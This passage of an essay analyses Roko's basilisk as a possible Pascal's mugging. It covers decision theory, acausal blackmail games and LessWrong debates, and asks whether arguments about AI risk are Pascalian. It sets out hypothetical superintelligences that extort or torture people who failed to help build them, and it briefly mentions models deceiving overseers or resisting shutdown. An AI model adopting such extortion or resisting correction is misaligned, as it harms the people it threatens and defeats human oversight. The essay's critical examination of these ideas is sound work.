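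There are three ways to respond. The first, called *reckless*, is to accept the final ticket. The second, called *timid*, is to reject some swap along the way, however much larger the prize becomes. The third is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Bounding utility and ignoring small probabilities are both timid. The leverage penalty and Karnofsky's adjustment only change how likely the victim thinks the payoff is, so they don't help against a devil whose odds are known.

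Some philosophers accept recklessness. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that any chance of a good enough outcome, however tiny, is better than a modest good that is certain. He accepts that this view, fanaticism, sounds absurd, but replies that people's intuitions about small probabilities are notoriously bad and that rejecting the view is worse. People who reject it must sometimes let the choice between two charities depend on what happened in ancient Egypt, which neither charity can affect. They must also either treat lotteries with the same structure differently or let tiny changes in probability outweigh any gain in value.

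Kosonen's dialogue "Pascal's Hell" shows what the fanatic has to accept. Satan offers Pascal a coin flip and says he will repeat the offer every fifty years. If the coin lands heads, there will be bliss on a vast number of planets. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer fifty years of agony. The chance of heads ever coming up is unimaginably small, but the number of planets is large enough to give the bet a positive expected value. Pascal accepts, and when the coin lands tails, he looks forward to the next offer.

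In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people can do without formal decision theory where it leads to paradox, as they have for most of history. This is a reasonable answer for a person facing the mugger, but it doesn't help Yudkowsky's AI designer, who has to write some rule into the machine.

Calling the basilisk a Pascal's mugging therefore does not refute it. Even if the label fits, it shows only that the basilisk shares a problem that nobody has solved without major drawbacks.

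### Testing the basilisk

Roko put the probability of punishment at 1 in 500, which is not tiny. At those odds, giving is worthwhile whenever the punishment would be more than 500 times as bad as the sacrifice. People reason the same way about insurance. In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Greg Lewis points out that people routinely guard against one-in-a-million risks, and argues that risks at least this likely should raise no worry about Pascal's mugging.

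Roko's figure may be much too high. An AI of the right kind would have to exist, reason as TDT describes, adopt the policy, be able to find or recreate the donor, and judge that the donor had given too little. If each condition has a 1% chance given the ones before it, the probability is one in 10 billion. Someone with a one-in-a-billion cutoff could ignore a probability that low, but the basilisk would still be about 10²⁹¹ times as likely as the stranger's 1,000-bit story.

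Thornley (2026) argues in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that whether a case is a Pascal's mugging depends on the chance that a person's own action averts the bad outcome, not on the chance of the outcome itself. A gift from one of Roko's donors has a minute chance of determining whether a benevolent AI is ever built. But if the AI is built and spares those who gave enough, the gift is certain to protect that donor. So a donor who gives out of fear is acting on a much larger probability than one who gives out of altruism.

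The stake is also limited in Roko's version. His AI punishes people to save more lives than it ruins, so it has a reason not to punish more than the threat requires. It would also be limited to the matter it could reach, which Yudkowsky puts at around 10⁸⁰ atoms. He thinks stakes of that order pose no special problem for expected value. A retelling can easily remove the limit. Someone could add that the AI will escape into a larger universe and torture 3↑↑↑↑3 copies of everyone who refused. The extra sentence adds few bits to the story's complexity and turns it into a true Pascal's mugging. If the punishment is eternal instead, the story becomes a version of Pascal's wager again.

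The basilisk also has no mugger. The stranger states his demand, which gives his victim at least some evidence connecting the five dollars with the deaths, and he takes the money. Roko's donor works out the demand, the penalty and the agent behind them without hearing from anybody. In this respect the donor is more like Pascal's bettor, who also reasons alone about a being that may not exist. Roko isn't the mugger either, because he opposed the design and wasn't collecting the money.

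*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* (2010), a LessWrong post, claims that committing to ignore blackmail solves Yudkowsky's version but not Bostrom's, because Bostrom's mugger makes a promise. But the commitment doesn't fully solve Yudkowsky's version either. A person known to refuse may meet fewer muggers, but if one turns up anyway, a 10⁻³⁰¹ chance that he is serious still outweighs five dollars. The commitment is more useful against the basilisk, where the numbers are smaller and the AI has nothing to gain by threatening people who won't respond.

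The two posts are most alike in their purpose. Yudkowsky and Roko each derived an unwelcome conclusion from a proposed way of building an AI and treated it as a reason to doubt the proposal. Yudkowsky doubted a way of calculating because it would expose an AI to extortion, while Roko doubted a goal, CEV, because it would lead an AI to extort people. Solving Yudkowsky's problem would not solve Roko's. An AI with bounded utility could safely ignore the stranger and still decide to punish a thousand donors, because that decision depends on saving some 150,000 lives a day, not on saving 3↑↑↑↑3.

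## The reasons rationalists give for refusing

Most rationalists who dismiss the basilisk deny that the AI would carry out its threat, rather than relying on a solution to Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky gave his reasons in an angry comment under Roko's post in 2010 and in a calmer explanation on Reddit in 2014, and LessWrong's wiki page expands on both. These sources contain three claims: an AI that already exists gains nothing by punishing people, no human knows enough about such an AI to be vulnerable to its blackmail, and people who never yield to blackmail give nobody a reason to threaten them.

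### Punishing people wastes resources

Like a Bob who reasons causally, an AI that already exists could not change what the donors of 2010 did, and punishing them would use up resources. Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle to the basilisk.

He also explained that the objection doesn't settle the matter, because it relies on the same causal reasoning that makes players defect in the prisoner's dilemma. TDT was one of several theories that challenged this reasoning. The objection is therefore strong for people who accept causal decision theory, but much weaker for Roko's intended readers, many of whom did not accept it.

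### No human knows the AI well enough

Alice could be blackmailed because she had Bob's source code, but nobody has the source code of a future superintelligence. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" knew enough to become a target of such blackmail, even by trying. In *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), the LessWrong moderator Raemon recommended his statement as still a fairly good explanation.

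The knowledge matters because the AI does best by bluffing, so that people obey out of fear and it never has to carry out the punishment. Bob can't bluff, since Alice would see it in his code. But someone who merely imagines a future AI will imagine the same thing whether or not the real one intends to punish, so the real one has no need to do it.

A commenter under *Worrying less about acausal extortion* asked why the AI wouldn't punish people anyway, if doing so made them even slightly more likely to cooperate. The answer depends on whether people can tell a sincere threat from a bluff. Suppose a frightened person has a 30% chance of complying in either case. Then punishment gains the AI nothing, however much it values compliance. If the person could detect sincerity a little, and the chance were 30.1% for a sincere threat and 30% for a bluff, a sincere threat would gain the AI a thousandth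 of the value of compliance. That might be enough to justify punishment for an AI with a universe at stake.

Much depends on how close to zero the difference is. In the LessWrong thread about acausal extortion, one participant recalled someone asking Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whether a superintelligence could push the relevant probability below about 1 in 10²⁴. Soares answered, "Flatly: yes." He may be right, but the participant reported no calculation behind the figure.

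The person who opened the thread had a better objection. Yudkowsky had once suggested that it could be rational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with an AI from another universe whose only goal is to make paperclips. A human would know very little about such an AI, and if that rough knowledge is enough for cooperation, perhaps it is also enough for blackmail.

Yudkowsky gave a partial reply in his 2014 statement. Agents who both want to cooperate have a reason to make themselves easy to understand, but a victim has no reason to work hard at making a blackmailer's threat credible. This protects humans mainly because they are poor at modelling superintelligences. Another commenter under Raemon's post agreed that AIs probably can't extort humans this way, but worried about what will happen once AIs can model one another.

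### Never yielding to blackmail

In 2010 Yudkowsky also described an "obvious equilibrium" in which people accept every acausal trade that benefits them and ignore all acausal blackmail. A small game shows why this might work. The victim first decides whether to pay if threatened. The AI predicts the victim's policy, then decides whether to commit to punishing non-payers. As in the story of Alice and Bob, the payment is worth 10 units to either side, and if the AI punishes the victim, the victim loses 100 and the AI loses 5.

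| Victim's policy | If the AI threatens | If the AI does not threaten | The AI's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when threatened | Victim −10, AI +10 | Both 0 | Threaten |
| Never pay | Victim −100, AI −5 | Both 0 | Do not threaten |

A victim who treats the threat as fixed gives in, because giving in (−10) is better than having the threat carried out (−100). If the victim realises that the threat depends on their policy, they refuse, because a policy of refusing means that no threat is made (0).

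The AI may have to guess the policy. If it thinks the victim will pay with probability *r*, it expects to gain

10*r* − 5(1 − *r*) = 15*r* − 5

from making the threat, which is worthwhile only if *r* is above one third. The cheaper punishment is, the less reassuring this becomes. If punishing cost the AI 0.01 units instead of 5, the threshold would fall to about 1 in 1,000, so a refuser would have to be extremely reliable to deter it.

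Refusers are also at risk if the AI can't tell them apart from everybody else. Suppose it must adopt one policy towards a crowd, 40% of whom would give in. It gains an average of 1 unit per person by threatening them all, and it then punishes the 60% who refuse. The person who started the LessWrong thread worried similarly that the argument shows only that blackmail fails against most people, which is little comfort to somebody who has already made themselves a target.

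Such a refusal does not deter Pascal's God, because he does not judge people to gain something from them. If everybody resolved never to believe for the sake of a reward, the probability that God exists would stay the same. The wager also works with the promise of heaven alone, which is an offer, and Yudkowsky's policy is to accept good offers.

Yudkowsky has since described a way to resist unfair demands without refusing every deal. Suppose two players can share $10 if they agree on a split, and get nothing otherwise. One player thinks $5 each is fair. If the other insists on $6, the first agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the other expects slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 and gains nothing by demanding more. The drawback is that both sometimes get nothing. Yudkowsky was writing about commitment races, in which agents compete to bind themselves first, not about the basilisk.

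Nobody has turned the policy into a complete theory. In 2010 Yudkowsky left the formal proof for later. According to LessWrong's wiki page, no one has yet defined an equilibrium free of blackmail, and nobody has formally shown that agents following theories like TDT would give in to it. If they would, according to the page, this would suggest that those theories were not the best theories of rational choice. That would be a reason to look for a better theory, but not evidence that one exists.

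Threats can be hard to distinguish from offers. Suppose that an AI builds a paradise and admits only the people who helped to create it. Those left outside could see their exclusion as a punishment, or see admission as a reward they didn't earn. Someone who accepts offers and ignores threats would help create the AI if they saw admission as a reward, but refuse if they saw exclusion as a punishment.

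### When tiny probabilities count

A person who accepts expected value, however small the probabilities, can't justify refusing just because punishment is very unlikely. In the earlier example with rival AIs, complying meant losing 1,000 units and being punished meant losing 10¹². If no rival would punish people for complying, refusing is right as long as the chance of punishment is below one in a billion. Soares's figure of 1 in 10²⁴ is far below that. But if the harm were greater than 10²⁷ units, complying would be better even at that probability.

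The arguments about wasted resources and human ignorance both lower the probability of punishment, but whoever retells the story can always offset that by making the punishment worse.

The policy of refusing is more likely to remain justified as the stakes grow, because complying may not reduce the danger. One participant in the LessWrong thread compared giving in to paying the danegeld, the tribute that English kings paid to Viking raiders, who then came back for more. If giving in attracts more punishment than it prevents, a larger stake strengthens the case for refusing.

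However, some AIs might punish people who refuse even when it gains them nothing, out of malice or because they committed to punishing before checking how their victims would respond. Complying would help against those AIs. Someone who strictly maximizes expected value has to decide which danger is greater, and nobody knows how to measure either.

### The worry that remains

On 26 April 2026 Horosphere, who had opened the thread some months earlier, published a longer post called "Roko's Basilisk may work on humans". It had a score of −8 when it appeared in the links under Raemon's guide. Horosphere had asked for a clear reason to ignore acausal extortion that was more persuasive than the reasons for not paying Pascal's mugger, and did not think anyone had given one.

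Horosphere's basilisk no longer has anything to do with CEV. It is any superintelligence that wants to exist and concludes that punishing people who failed to help would make it exist in more possible worlds. Horosphere argued that this is much more plausible than the mugger's story, because the AI would arise on the same planet as its victims, perhaps within a few decades. The other arguments in the post answer common reasons for dismissing the threat:

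- **Cost.** The AI could keep the cost down by punishing people in only a small, randomly chosen share of worlds.
- **Refusal.** Some people learned about the policy too late to be sure that adopting it would protect them, and some of the people frightened by the basilisk are likely to give in.
- **Norms among AIs.** Superintelligences might agree not to extort one another and still not extend this protection to humans.

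The point about resources doesn't answer Yudkowsky. An AI that punished people in only one world in a million would still use more resources than one that punished nobody, and the people it threatened couldn't tell the difference. The point about refusal is stronger, for the same reason that people in a crowd who refuse a threat may suffer because others give in.

The argument about norms responds to Andrew Critch, whose essay on "acausal normalcy" Raemon recommends to worried readers. Critch expects that distant civilisations would rarely need to simulate one another, because short proofs about what others would agree to take much less computation. He also thinks dealing with one partner at a time is inefficient, so civilisations would look for norms that many of them could support. Raemon compares humanity in such a society to a child in a room full of adults, some friendly and some not.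 In the earlier thread, Horosphere had replied that superintelligences might have no more qualms about humans than humans have about killing microbes with soap. Neither side has much evidence about how such a society would work, if one exists.

Horosphere also put the burden of proof on people who say the AI won't torture anyone, because torture would be so much worse than anything on the other side. This makes the argument Pascalian after all, since a worse harm requires a stronger reassurance, and no reassurance would be enough if the harm were terrible enough. Horosphere replied to this charge that the probability might be around 1%, in which case the argument needs no exotic reasoning and the dispute is about whether 1% is remotely right. A reply in another LessWrong thread, *Is acausal extortion possible*, called the "epistemic barriers" severe, since people don't even know whether the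 other possible worlds in these arguments exist.

Raemon doubts that more argument will help people who are already frightened. About once a month, a new user brings this worry to the moderators, and often answers each explanation with another special case. Raemon advises people to stop thinking about the basilisk, because doing so is either dangerous or a waste of time. The guide recommends sleep, exercise, friends and, if the worry persists, professional help. This is sensible advice for an anxious person, but it isn't the argument Horosphere asked for.

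### Was deleting the post Pascalian?

Yudkowsky is open to a similar charge. He thought Roko's argument failed, yet he deleted it and banned the subject for years, apparently because he saw a small chance that some version of it would work. In 2010 he wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences "an increased motive to do extremely evil things" and that people should be extremely cautious about giving them such a motive.

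In 2014 Yudkowsky said he had never believed Roko's version. According to RationalWiki, he put the probability that a Friendly AI would torture people who hadn't helped it at "~0". But he feared that someone might make one of the many possible variants work. He compared posting the idea to the vandalism in David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", in which people spray-paint an image that destroys the mind of anyone who sees it. He said that since nobody could benefit from seeing Roko's idea, "its probability of being true was irrelevant".

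This resembles Pascal's claim that any probability above zero is enough, but the reason is different. The mugger's victim hands over money because the stake is enormous. Yudkowsky assumed that nothing of value would be lost by deleting the post, so even a small chance of a modest harm justified deleting it. Similarly, someone who dislikes mushrooms loses nothing by turning down a wild one, so they needn't work out how many are poisonous.

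But the assumption was wrong. If Roko was right about CEV, his post was a useful warning to AI designers, and even a mistaken argument could have shown where TDT needed work. Deleting the post also drew attention to the idea. In *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, a 2014 LessWrong discussion of a webcomic that mentioned the basilisk, one user complained that this attention was foreseeable and had damaged the site's reputation. Another thought the post should have been "a teaching moment", but found that Yudkowsky's explanation cleared things up. A third said Yudkowsky could hardly complain about people learning of the basilisk from RationalWiki when he had prevented them from discussing it on LessWrong. Yudkowsky later called the removal "a huge mistake".

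Some of the harm Yudkowsky wanted to prevent was already happening, since Roko had reported that one person was having nightmares. His fear of unknown variants comes closer to Pascal's reasoning, because he gave no estimate of how likely a working variant was. But his main error was to overlook ordinary drawbacks, which an expected value calculation would have included.

### How rationalists separate AI risk from the wager

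Critics apply the Pascal label to concern about AI in general as well as to the basilisk. Yudkowsky objected to this use of the label in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, published on 18 March 2009, more than a year before Roko's post. His example was cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. He argued that when people hear the reward might be a thousand extra years of life, they think of Pascal and assume the probability must be tiny, but the size of a payoff is not evidence of its probability. In his view, Pascal's argument fails because the probability of its payoff is tiny and rival gods offset it.

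He later repeated the point in capitals, in a LessWrong comment that begins *PASCAL’S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*. The dispute concerned a talk that estimated the chance of current AI safety work saving humanity. The speaker multiplied an 80% chance that somebody eventually builds advanced AI, an 80% chance that it kills everyone if it has no safeguards, a 40% chance that people manage to build the safeguards, and a 30% chance that current work is the reason they succeed:

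0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 ≈ 0.077.

The talk put this probability at 7%. Yudkowsky questioned some of the inputs but said that people sensibly start internet companies at similar odds. He also said he would disown any argument for his institute that put the chance of AI safety work saving the world at 1 in 2,000 or less.

His opponent answered that Pascal, too, had started from even odds, and that a donor would have to be remarkably confident to put a 30% chance on one particular organisation making the difference between survival and extinction. Yudkowsky accepted that each extra dollar buys only a minute chance of success, but said this is true of any large project that either succeeds or fails. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's Mugging* compares work on AI safety to voting. It also points out that a 1 in 100 risk per century is a 1 in 5.2 billion risk per minute, so it would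 be ignored under a one-in-a-billion cutoff. This is a good argument for a society deciding how much to spend on safety, but it is less decisive for a single donor, whose own chance of making the difference remains small, as Thornley's argument about muggings implies.

Current estimates of the danger itself are far from tiny. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who puts the odds at perhaps 1% argues that even a 1% chance isn't Pascalian, since about 1% of Americans are in prison or jail and nobody has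 trouble reasoning about them.

A reader of that essay replied that it had answered the wrong criticism. Some advocates say that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than almost anything else because septillions of people might live in the future. In their argument, the tiny probability is the chance that such a future arrives. A high risk of extinction makes that chance even smaller, which strengthens the comparison with Pascal. The reply is fair, but it does not affect anyone whose concern is for the people alive today.

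Other critics doubt the probability estimates. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* objects that most stories of AI doom depend on "compounding assumptions and intuitive leaps", and that the experts' forecasts come without supporting evidence. The assumptions matter because if disaster requires five steps, its probability is 59% when each step has a 90% chance, but 3% when each has a 50% chance. Attendees at an AI safety summit gave estimates from 5% to 95% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with a median of 25%. Axios observes that people inside a laboratory can say 10% to mean that they are enormously uncertain about a technology without precedent.

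A probability can be poorly supported without being tiny. If Hubinger's figure is a hundred times too high, the risk is still around 1 in 1,000. The critics have a stronger point when they say that a number may reflect only ignorance, as Pascal's even odds did. But Pascal ruled out any test for God from the start, whereas researchers can test some of the assumptions behind an AI forecast and revise the number, for example by checking whether models deceive their overseers or resist shutdown.
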